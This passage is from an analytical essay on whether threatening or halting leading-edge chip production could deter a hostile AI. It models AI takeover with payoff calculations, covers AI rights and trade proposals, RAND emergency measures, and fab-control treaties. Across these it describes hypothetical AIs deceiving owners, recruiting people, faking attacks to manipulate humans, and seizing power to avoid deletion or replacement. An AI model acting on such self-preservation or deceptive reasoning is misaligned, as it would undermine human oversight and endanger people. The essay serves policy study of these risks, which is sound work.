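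Even an AI with capable robots would need years to replace a lost fab. TSMC takes three to five years to build a fab and bring it to full production. If AI saved six months of that, the work would still take about two and a half to four and a half years, assuming that toolmakers could still supply the machines. Faster fault-finding might shorten this further.

### Robots in fabs in late 2026

Robots now inspect some fabs, but people still do most of the repairs. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that doesn't make leading-edge chips, has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot in Vermont for more than four years. In Singapore, two Spots work in the sub-fab, the area beneath the production floor that holds pumps and other support equipment. They completed more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026 with a 99 percent success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries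 to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026).

A 1 percent failure rate over 90,000 inspections means about 900 failures, or roughly four a day. A failed inspection hardly matters because someone can repeat it, but the same rate would be far too high for repairs, since a robot that fitted the wrong seal could ruin many wafers.

GlobalFoundries will begin testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027, according to Kommersant's *Человекоподобных роботов Atlas впервые испытают на заводах по выпуску чипов* (2026). The companies call this the first programme of its kind in chipmaking, but they haven't said which jobs Atlas will try. Samsung has formed a team to build robots for its fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects the team to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers.

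Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also agreeing on a common standard for charging robots as the industry moves towards unmanned fabs (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). This is a modest step, but competitors would have little reason to agree on a standard unless they expected to use many robots.

Outside fabs, robots are improving quickly at light work. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation tasks that he thought current systems could not do. Within months, Binder reports, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson's harder follow-up set remained undone when Binder wrote. Demonstrations are also weak evidence of how long a robot would last in a factory. Experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*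 (2026) warn that humanoids may not deliver the efficiency their makers promise.

Production of humanoid robots is still small. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, and the American firms Figure and 1X have each opened factories that can make about 10,000 a year. Boston Dynamics (2026) began making the commercial version of Atlas in January and had already promised all of the year's robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. Cotra and Lee say they would change their forecasts if production or the robots' abilities grew much faster or slower than they expect. Lee would also watch the cost of repairs.

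### Could an AI get people to make chips for it?

A hostile AI wouldn't need robots if people kept making chips and it could get hold of them. The easiest way would be to buy them. An AI with money could do this through a company that looked ordinary, and the staff at TSMC wouldn't know who the real customer was.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems could recruit people with money, threats, lies or promises of good treatment later, and have those people rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AI systems could also fake their activity inside a company so that its owners thought the AI was working for them. Karnofsky argues that with enough income, the AI systems could go on to build factories.

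AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder to persuade or enslave everyone with the necessary skills, because the chip supply chain stretches across many countries with different politics. This is a good objection if the AI has openly turned hostile. Before then, most workers wouldn't need persuading, because they would just be doing their jobs. Afterwards, an AI that controlled a government or an army might keep some fabs running with threats, though frightened workers could make mistakes on purpose and few people could tell.

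### When would destroying the fabs matter most?

Skilled fab workers and toolmakers' engineers are a chokepoint of their own because they are few, take years to train and have no ready substitute. This chokepoint weakens if an AI can guide unskilled people through the same jobs, because almost anyone could then replace a worker who refused. This could happen long before robots can do the work.

The value of destroying the fabs therefore changes as AI becomes less dependent:

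| What the AI can do | How people could stop chip production | What destroying the fabs would add |
|---|---|---|
| Neither run nor rebuild fabs without willing experts | Refuse to work or to supply parts | Little, unless the AI can deceive or coerce the experts |
| Keep existing fabs running with robots or coerced workers, but not build new ones | Refusing may no longer work | The most: production stops until people rebuild |
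| Build fabs and their machines by itself | Only by force, again and again | A delay, probably of several years |

Today's AI is in the first row. Workers could close a fab by walking out and return once the danger had passed, which would be far cheaper than wrecking it. Destroying the fab would still guard against an AI that had tricked people into continuing to work, but only if somebody had discovered the deception.

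Destroying the fabs would matter most in the second row, because running a working fab is much easier than building one and its suppliers from nothing. Even then, the AI could use its existing chips to work on robots, so the loss of new chips would matter only if it lasted longer than that work took.

People may not know when AI has moved from one row to the next. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human jobs are essential.

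## Would the threat of destroying chip production restrain a hostile AI?

The threat of losing the fabs might persuade an AI not to turn against people, though destroying them wouldn't stop an AI that already holds chips. An AI that wants much more computing power could trade with people for it over many years, or it could try to seize everything at once. If it would lose the chip industry by seizing everything, trade might be the better choice.

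### The argument for trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument, though it isn't about fabs. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher (not the Goldstein who wrote about Taiwan's "silicon trap"), consider an AI with roughly human abilities whose goals differ from its owner's. The law treats that AI as property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will, and has good reason to if a replacement would serve the owner better. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and each side has reason to make its first attack decisive, before the other can retaliate.

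Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In their version, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't change its choice, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in exchange for computing time. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, since the loser wouldn't be around to sue, but they could enforce small deals like this one. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a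 successful attack.

That sum leaves out how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI cared less about later gains, trade would generally just need more deals to come out ahead. But this is true only of a very patient AI. If the AI values each deal at a fraction p of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

3 ÷ (1 − p)

which exceeds 5,000 only if p is above 0.9994. At one deal a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year from now at 80 percent or more of the same gain today. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would have no reason to wait that long. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likewise warns that a system facing replacement may take significant risks.

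Salib and Goldstein also note that war uses up some resources and wrecks others. A side that expects to lose can destroy what it owns, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. Fabs would be a natural target for such destruction. By their reasoning, an AI could ignore these losses only if it could win using few resources, and so quickly that people had no time to ruin anything.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, explains how the cost of war makes room for a deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of everything. Each can expect

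0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent

of the total from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives them more than 40 percent. If losing the chip industry raised the destruction to 50 percent, each would expect only 25 percent, and many more splits would suit both.

The extra damage could even prevent a war between two overconfident sides. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. If war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake, each expects fighting to leave it with 56 percent of the original total, and no split can give both sides that much. If war would destroy 50 percent, each expects only 35 percent, so an even split would be better for both than fighting.

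Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies are weak evidence about AI, because an AI, unlike the people in them, might be able to copy itself or expect to outgrow its need for the other side.

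### A simple model of the threat

Suppose that seizing power is worth V to an AI if chip production survives and v if it doesn't. Peaceful trade is worth T, and people manage to destroy chip production with probability d. An AI that seized power could expect

(1 − d) × V + d × v

Trade is the better choice if this is less than T, which means that

d > (V − T) ÷ (V − v)

With invented values of 100 for V, 60 for T and 20 for v, the right-hand side is 40 ÷ 80, so the threat works if people would succeed more than half the time. If v is above T, no threat works, because the AI would rather have power without fabs than peace with the fabs intact.

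The value of v depends on how many chips the AI holds and how much it can do without people. V is 100 and T is 60 throughout the table.

| The AI's position if it seized power and lost the fabs | v | Chance of destruction needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Few chips, and people must supply power and repairs | 5 | above 42% |
| A moderate stock of chips and some capable robots | 20 | above 50% |
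| A large stock of chips and robots that can maintain it | 50 | above 80% |
| A large stock, and the ability to rebuild fabs within years | 70 | no threat works |

The first row assumes the AI could trick or force people into running captured fabs, since otherwise the fabs would be worth little to it.

The risk of losing the fight also helps deter the AI, so the threat of destruction doesn't have to be enough by itself. Suppose there is a one in five chance that people defeat the AI and leave it with nothing. Trying to seize power is then worth 0.8 × (100 − 80d), and the chance of destruction (d) needed to deter it falls from 50 percent to about 31 percent.

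### What would peace be worth to the AI?

The value of trade matters as much as the threat. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that people will shut it down however well it behaves, trade is worth 30 to it instead of 60. People would then have to destroy production with a probability above

(100 − 30) ÷ (100 − 20) = 87.5 percent

If the AI puts the chance of shutdown above two thirds, trade is worth less than 20 to it and the threat fails. People would therefore have to combine the threat with a believable promise not to shut the AI down.

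Present law makes that promise hard to believe, because an owner can take everything an AI earns. An AI whose goals mostly matched its owner's would still get much of what it wanted by working for the owner, so T wouldn't be zero. But the AIs whose goals match least are the most likely to turn hostile, and they have the least to gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights would be more believable than a bare promise not to shut AIs down, because people would profit from keeping those rights in place. This seems right about people as a group, but a single company might still profit more from deleting an AI and keeping its earnings.

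Trade also has value only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI could use some of its computing power either for research worth 100 to it or to direct robots that maintain a data centre. If it could pay people 10 to do the maintenance, it would gain 90 by hiring them, even if the robots did the job better.

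This works because chips are scarce. If an AI could make as many chips as it liked, it could do both jobs itself, and it might value the land and electricity that people use more than their labour. The chokepoints in chip production therefore help make people worth trading with, even if no one threatens to destroy that production.

What people sell to an AI could also undermine the threat. Suppose the AI takes its payment in chips, and this raises v from 20 by 5 points a year. After eight years v would reach 60, and the threat would no longer work. Goldstein describes the general problem of bargains that change the balance of power between the parties. His example is the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give whoever held it a decisive advantage, so neither Israel nor its neighbour could safely give it up. If people could see that the threat would eventually stop working, they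 might attack the AI early, and an AI that expected this might attack first.

Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. The law would stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if the AI used its wealth to become more able to harm people. They also advise against giving AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits would slow the rise in v but would also reduce T for an AI that valued such freedoms. People could rent out computing time instead of handing over chips, but this would help only if they could still cut off the data centres in a crisis.

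Cooperation also depends on having no known end date. If both sides knew when AI would stop needing people, the AI would plan to attack on that date. People would do better to attack before it, the AI would do better to attack before that, and so on back to the present. Nobody knows when AI will become self-sufficient, which makes it harder for people to prepare but may also help keep the peace.

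### Several AIs with different needs

Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, partly because identical copies of one system might share goals and act together. AIs from different companies might not, and some would depend on new chips much more than others.

Suppose three AIs each value trade at 60 and successful seizure at 100, but differ in v, the value of seizure if people destroy chip production. The first has few chips of its own, so v is 10. The second has a large stock, so v is 40. The third could build its own fabs, so v is 70. The threat deters the first AI if the probability of destruction is above 44 percent, and the second if it is above 67 percent. It doesn't deter the third, which would prefer seizure to trade even if destruction were certain. If the probability were 60 percent, only the first AI would prefer trade.

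That AI would then have a reason to help people stop the other two, because their attack could cost it the chips it needs. But if it warned people and they failed to act, it might end up with nothing. Suppose that joining the attack gives it the usual mixture of outcomes:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46

Warning people gives the AI 60 if they stop the attack and nothing if they don't. It should therefore warn them only if it thinks their chance of success is above 46 ÷ 60, or about 77 percent. A government that wanted AIs to report one another would need to show that it could use the information.

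The third AI might offer the first a share of its chips to change sides. The first might not believe the offer, because the third would be more powerful and would soon have no need of its help. But Goldstein suggests that AIs could develop ways to enforce agreements among themselves, such as pooling money in digital currencies and punishing defectors with cyberattacks.

An AI with many chips, the kind that worries people most, might even want people to destroy the fabs, because its rivals could then no longer catch up. It could fake an attack by another system so that people carry out the threat.

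New chips may also matter less to today's AIs than to their successors. A company that buys more chips will probably use them to train and run a newer model with somewhat different goals. The older model would lose nothing if the fabs were destroyed, because it never expected to use their chips. The threat works best on AIs that expect to get the new chips themselves, or that care about successors with similar goals.

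### Could people carry out the threat?

People would succeed only if they noticed the hostility in time, covered enough of the world's fabs, accepted the harm to themselves and kept the AI from interfering. Suppose the chance of meeting each condition, once the earlier ones hold, is 80 percent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41 percent

This is below the 50 percent in the main example, although each chance seems high on its own. Each would have to be above 84 percent for the result to reach 50 percent.

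Whether the threat deters an AI depends on how likely the AI thinks people are to succeed in destroying the fabs, and its estimate may be wrong. Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war, because AI abilities are hard to measure, no such war has ever happened and both sides have reason to bluff. People could reveal their preparations to prove that they can destroy the fabs, but the AI would then know what to interfere with.

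Noticing the danger may be the least reliable step. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the policy research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They add that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone detects it.

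People might also notice an attack and blame the wrong party. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Mistakenly blaming China could protect a hostile AI's chip supply, because a government that thought it was fighting China would want its own fabs working at full speed.

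Destroying the fabs six months after an AI seized power would still deny it most of their benefit, because it would need years of new chips to get the full benefit. But someone would have to remain free to destroy them. If the AI took control within hours, the threat would depend on preparations that worked without further orders.

It is also unclear what should trigger the destruction. Goldstein notes that human enemies limit their wars by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. AIs and people may share no such boundaries. A threat to destroy the fabs over every AI that copied itself without permission would be absurd. If people instead waited for an open takeover, an AI could advance by steps that were each too small to justify losing the fabs.

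Covering the fabs against a hostile AI is harder than in the plans for Taiwan, which were meant to keep one island's factories from one enemy. Working fabs in South Korea and Arizona would help the defenders in a Taiwan conflict, but a hostile AI could try to capture them. Suppose that losing only Taiwan's fabs would leave the AI with a value of 60 instead of 20. Trade is also worth 60, so the threat would not deter the AI even if those fabs were certain to be destroyed.

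Each rival government would want the other to give up its fabs first. China would gain an enormous advantage if everyone else's leading-edge production disappeared, and Washington would suspect a trick if Beijing proposed it. Because making an AI chip requires every step of production, governments would have to cover only one indispensable step, but they would have to cover it everywhere. That makes the task smaller, but it still can't succeed without both China and the United States.

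Leaders would also have to accept the harm. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI needs to survive: data centres, networks, robots, power and production. He puts shutting down power and production in the most extreme class of response, which would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for an imminent threat to human control that had been confirmed with extremely high confidence, and he would require approval at the highest political level.

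This seems right for the power grid but too severe for leading-edge chips alone. Losing the fabs could cost trillions of dollars, but hospitals and waterworks could keep using the equipment they have. An AI should therefore find a threat against the fabs more believable than one against the grid. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be more willing to authorise drastic measures if their countries had prepared to live with the damage.

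Taiwan's leaders might hesitate to destroy their fabs because the island would need them after a war. People who expected to lose control of the world permanently would have less reason to preserve the fabs. To discourage them from destroying the fabs, a hostile AI might promise to treat people well if they surrendered the fabs intact. An AI that no longer needed people would have little reason to keep that promise, but frightened leaders might accept it anyway.

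An AI skilled at hacking or persuasion could also block an order to destroy the fabs, or convince the people responsible that the crisis wasn't real. If it gained control of the means of destruction, it could threaten to destroy the fabs itself, which would be to its advantage if it needed new chips less than people did.

Gruetzemacher's general answer is to rely on physical limits that even a very intelligent system can't get around, and to design emergency mechanisms so that they disconnect systems if anyone tampers with them. That is sensible for a switch that people can reset. A mechanism that destroyed fabs whenever it failed would be much more dangerous. If it had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

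1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Gruetzemacher accepts that false alarms make automatic mechanisms unsuitable for the most extreme measures, except perhaps with very high thresholds. A mechanism that only paused production would make mistakes tolerable but, like a remote shutdown of Taiwan's machines, would be a weaker deterrent than destruction.

Gruetzemacher nevertheless argues that believable containment measures would deter hostile AIs by making a takeover harder to plan. This is plausible for an AI with a lot to lose, but an AI about to be deleted might do better to attempt a takeover with poor odds than to do nothing.

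### Faster emergency measures

If the threat failed, destroying the fabs would take effect far too slowly to stop an attack already under way. In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. Vermeer excludes ways to deter or coerce an AI, and assumes that the AI can survive without people to maintain it. A threat against the fabs is least likely to restrain that kind of AI.

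The first measure is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which might damage the electronics that an AI runs on. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take 150 explosions, because each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows cuts it to about a tenth of its strength. The electricity grid might be damaged more than the data centres, which could leave people worse off than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

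Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, but Vermeer finds no central switch. Disrupting how networks route traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, since American organisations run nine of the twelve groups of central servers. But stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the system working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

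Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove it. The hunters could run on whole data centres, while the hostile AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But a hunter might need as much independence as its target to beat it, and people could then lose control of both. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has shown that they would.

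| Measure | How soon it might work | Effect on chips already in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | At once | Uncertain | Damage to power grids and risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Within about a day | None, but it could separate an AI's copies | No central switch |
| Specialised AI | Unknown | Could free them from the hostile AI | Untested, and people might lose control of it |
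| Destroying chip production | Over years | None | The AI can keep using the chips it has |

If people knew which data centres the AI was running in, cutting their power would usually be a better first step than any of these, because it would be quick and reversible. Vermeer leaves such local measures out of the study but suggests they would be preferable to a pulse when the targets are known.

Emergency measures could also make the threat against the fabs more effective. Take the AI for which v is 70, so that no threat against the fabs works. If people could also deprive it of half its remaining capacity, v might fall to 35, and it would prefer trade if the chance of destruction were above

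(100 − 60) ÷ (100 − 35) ≈ 62 percent

Threatening to destroy the fabs reinforces the threat to destroy an AI's chips, because an AI with working fabs could replace the chips it lost. This assumes that the AI can't yet rebuild fabs quickly and that it expects to lose both the chips and the fabs.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread around the world, and that planning with other countries beforehand would allow faster and less harmful responses than acting alone. A threat to destroy chip production depends even more on that planning, because no government controls all the fabs and the threat can't be expected to deter an AI unless a plan already exists.

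## Could chip production be stopped in advance by agreement?

Governments could also stop AI chip production before any AI turned hostile, while they still controlled the fabs. There would then be fewer chips if an AI did turn hostile, and nobody would have to destroy anything during a crisis. People discussed versions of this idea before today's AI industry existed.

### An early case for regulating fabs

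In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued around 2012 that a group of powerful states could delay whole brain emulation by regulating the few factories that made the best processors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Whole brain emulation, the essay's main concern, is a working computer copy of a human brain. It would need enormous computing power, and many people considered it dangerous.

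Gwern thought economies of scale would keep regulation from driving chipmaking into many small or secret fabs. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and more than $9 billion in 2012. Twenty companies manufactured at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five at 22 nanometres. Chipmakers also learn to make better chips at lower cost with practice, so the largest producers keep increasing their lead. Splitting production among small fabs would still serve the regulators' aim, because it would make chips scarcer and more expensive.

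Nuclear weapons were the main precedent. Many people in the 1940s expected them to spread to any country that wanted them, but Gwern counted only eight nuclear powers 67 years after Hiroshima, and the newcomers' bombs were crude. This suggests that states can hold back the most advanced technology more easily than old, simple technology. But the United States chose not to attack the Soviet nuclear programme, though it had a clearer reason to than anyone would have for attacking fabs. Gwern was therefore almost certain that no country would ever bomb fabs to delay AI. Gwern also doubted that China would join an agreement, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international rules.

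The essay's prediction about centralisation has held up well, since only one company now makes leading-edge chips in bulk. The forecasts it cited that new fabs would stop paying for themselves between 2015 and 2025 were wrong. China matters more than it did, because it now makes 7-nanometre processors. The biggest change is that regulating fabs would now slow AI itself, because modern AI needs vast numbers of chips. Gwern had expected slower hardware to help AI arrive before brain emulation, because AI might need clever software more than computing power.

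### Monitored production, with a ban in reserve

The most detailed current plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 took. The coalition would enforce the ban by controlling chips.

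Inspectors would start in the fabs that make processors and high-bandwidth memory. They would follow each AI chip through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installed it in a declared data centre. A factory they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could track it.

Treaty members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, even to another member. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can keep making chips for much longer. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

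The United States and China could also cap annual production of AI chips at a level that would replace old ones and allow modest growth. If between 9 and 26 percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents assumed earlier failed each year, replacing them would take 3.6 to 10.4 million a year. Companies were on course to sell 32 to 40 million in 2026, so a cap that allowed only replacement would cut production by at least two thirds.

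If monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs made only other kinds of chip. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They prefer monitored production because a ban would lose the benefits of using more chips for safe purposes.

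This kind of inspection has precedents. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch former missile plants for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the trucks that left. Taiwan's disputed status is a difficulty, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, without having joined the nuclear treaty. However, as Scher and colleagues admit, a chip's abilities are much harder to judge from the outside than a missile's.

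### Is a halt easier to check than supervised production?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, graded the tools for controlling fabs. It rated a measure "high" if it faced no technological hurdle and "low" if it had no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
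| Shutting down fabs in a way that others can verify | High |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain built-in controls | Low |

Verifying that a fab has closed is easier than supervising one that is still running, because satellite images and electricity use can show that production has stopped. Barnett and colleagues therefore outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in new AI chip production that rival states could each verify for themselves.

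This advantage largely disappears if the fabs stay open for other work, because a fab that makes phone processors looks much the same from space as one that makes AI processors. Governments could close the fabs completely and give up many other advanced chips, or keep the fabs open and rely on inspectors inside. They might instead concentrate on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which would not affect most phone chips, but packaging capacity is the easiest part to rebuild.

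In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine where enforcement would fail first. They divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. To control new chips, they would track every one from the fab onwards, refuse transfers outside the system and halt any fab that inspectors couldn't track. They think this would work today because nobody could secretly build a fab able to make frontier AI chips. Their last resort is a complete production halt.

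Hidden chips are the weakest point of such an agreement. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot, but one with 100 fits in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and researchers had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

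They also compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two would cap chip production. One is MIRI's. The other, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would register the components that advanced fabs need and have an international body track them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material.

### Dismantling the whole supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger called for governments to get rid of both existing advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand over chips, perhaps well above the market price. They would also monitor people with the relevant skills so that nobody restarted the industry in secret.

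Krueger's best argument is that removing the hardware early could avoid two later responses by governments. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments may gradually resort to watching everyone's computers. If a disaster surprises them, they may bomb data centres and risk a world war.

He expects consumers to lose little except AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. This is too optimistic if the fabs close, since the companies that make AI chips also make the processors for phones and laptops. His proposal could leave older fabs open to make those processors, but governments would then have to inspect them.

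Scher and colleagues considered a similar plan and decided against it. The plan's main advantage is a longer breakout time, the time a country would need to build a superintelligence after abandoning the agreement. A country might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure if the chips and the supply chain were gone, but it could start training at once if both were intact. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time because they think inspectors can track chips and because existing AI models are useful. Their choice depends heavily on other governments reacting to a violation within weeks or months.

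### Concentration or resilience?

All these plans are easier to carry out while few companies and countries can make the chips. In the paper on lost options cited earlier, Barnett calls this concentration a governance asset that states should preserve. He thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. If chipmaking spread, states would struggle to regain control over it. He rates a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, since a government can change its mind, but algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

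Spreading production would also make the other problems worse, because more untracked chips would give people more hardware for using better algorithms or training one model across many small sites. Barnett warns that nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so governments may discover the limit only after passing it. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, and says states should at least allow its export only to places likely to accept inspections later.

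The policy of building fabs in more countries is meant to keep a war or an earthquake in Taiwan from stopping chip production, but it would also make production harder for anyone to shut down, including by agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supports this policy. It argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI much more than China's, and that governments should subsidise fabs on their own territory.

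The conflict is less severe for an agreement than for destruction. Destroying chip production requires it to be concentrated in a few places, but an agreement requires only that a few governments control it. The United States would have to join any serious agreement, so a new fab in Arizona adds a site to inspect but no new government to persuade. A fab in a country that has none today adds both a site and a government. Suppose every country with leading-edge fabs has to join, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. With four countries, the chance that all join is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With eight, it falls to about 43 percent.

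Export controls can also backfire. They slow the spread of fabs, but they have given China a strong reason to develop its own lithography machines. If it succeeds, there will be a second supply chain that the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can't stop by withholding equipment.

### Threats between states

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a voluntary halt. Militaries want the abilities a halt would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

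The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or, at worst, military strikes on data centres. States would announce in advance what would provoke each response, to prevent misunderstandings, and would put large data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, so they could tell a rival's dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

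Unlike the threats in the previous section, these are directed at governments, which have cities and economies to lose. They also don't require a treaty. But they target particular projects, so fabs would keep adding to the world's stock of chips throughout the standoff. A state would also have to notice a rival's progress in time, and sabotaging a data centre would do little against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

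Threats and agreements may be compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize treaties without verification or force, while MIRI's draft is largely about verification and lets members disrupt a violator's AI development if sanctions fail. A threat could also lead to an agreement. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war. The United States then accepts limits that inspectors enforce mostly on American soil, perhaps also sharing some of the economic gains with China.

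### An agreed halt compared with destruction

| | Agreed halt | Destroying the fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Needs negotiation, probably years before a crisis | Possible during a crisis, if someone has prepared |
| Restarting production | Months, or longer after a long halt | Four to six years if only Taiwan's fabs are lost |
| Cost | Mainly lost AI chips | Lost chips of every kind, rebuilding and perhaps a war |
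| Verification | Inspections for as long as the halt lasts | Damage is visible, so others need only watch for rebuilding |
| Existing chips | Can include rules to find and monitor them | No effect |

The restart time for an agreed halt is a guess, because no leading-edge fab has ever stood idle for years. It assumes that companies keep their staff and maintain the machines during the halt.

Acting early matters because, at recent growth rates, a two-year delay could leave up to nine times as many chips for a hostile AI to capture. But leaders are much more likely to accept a large sacrifice once the danger is obvious, which is the main practical argument for also having an emergency option.

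A halt to chip production would be easy to reverse, which makes it less risky to try but also easier to break. If governments decided after three years that the danger had been exaggerated, they could restart the fabs. A government that wanted to cheat could also restart them, and an AI that gained control of a country would have working fabs. A halt therefore protects against a future hostile AI only while people can still enforce it.

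A halt would also be expensive. AI processors and other high-performance chips bring in about two thirds of TSMC's revenue, or some $114 billion in 2026. Much of that would disappear, and investors who had paid for new fabs and data centres would demand compensation. Still, the world would keep its chips for phones, cars and hospitals, and would avoid the far larger losses of a war.

The greatest advantage of an agreement is probably that it could cover existing chips. MIRI's draft would give members 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, where inspectors could have them switched off.

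### Would states agree, and would they cheat?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe superintelligence has even a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. That may be right, but leaders who believed it might also conclude they had to build a safe version before a rival built a dangerous one. The draft therefore includes a staged plan that starts with sharing information and adds restrictions as trust grows.

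MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement wouldn't need worldwide membership, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could deter and detect outsiders. This is convincing for a country without fabs, since its chips would wear out and it couldn't buy more, but the argument fails if a major chip producer stays out.

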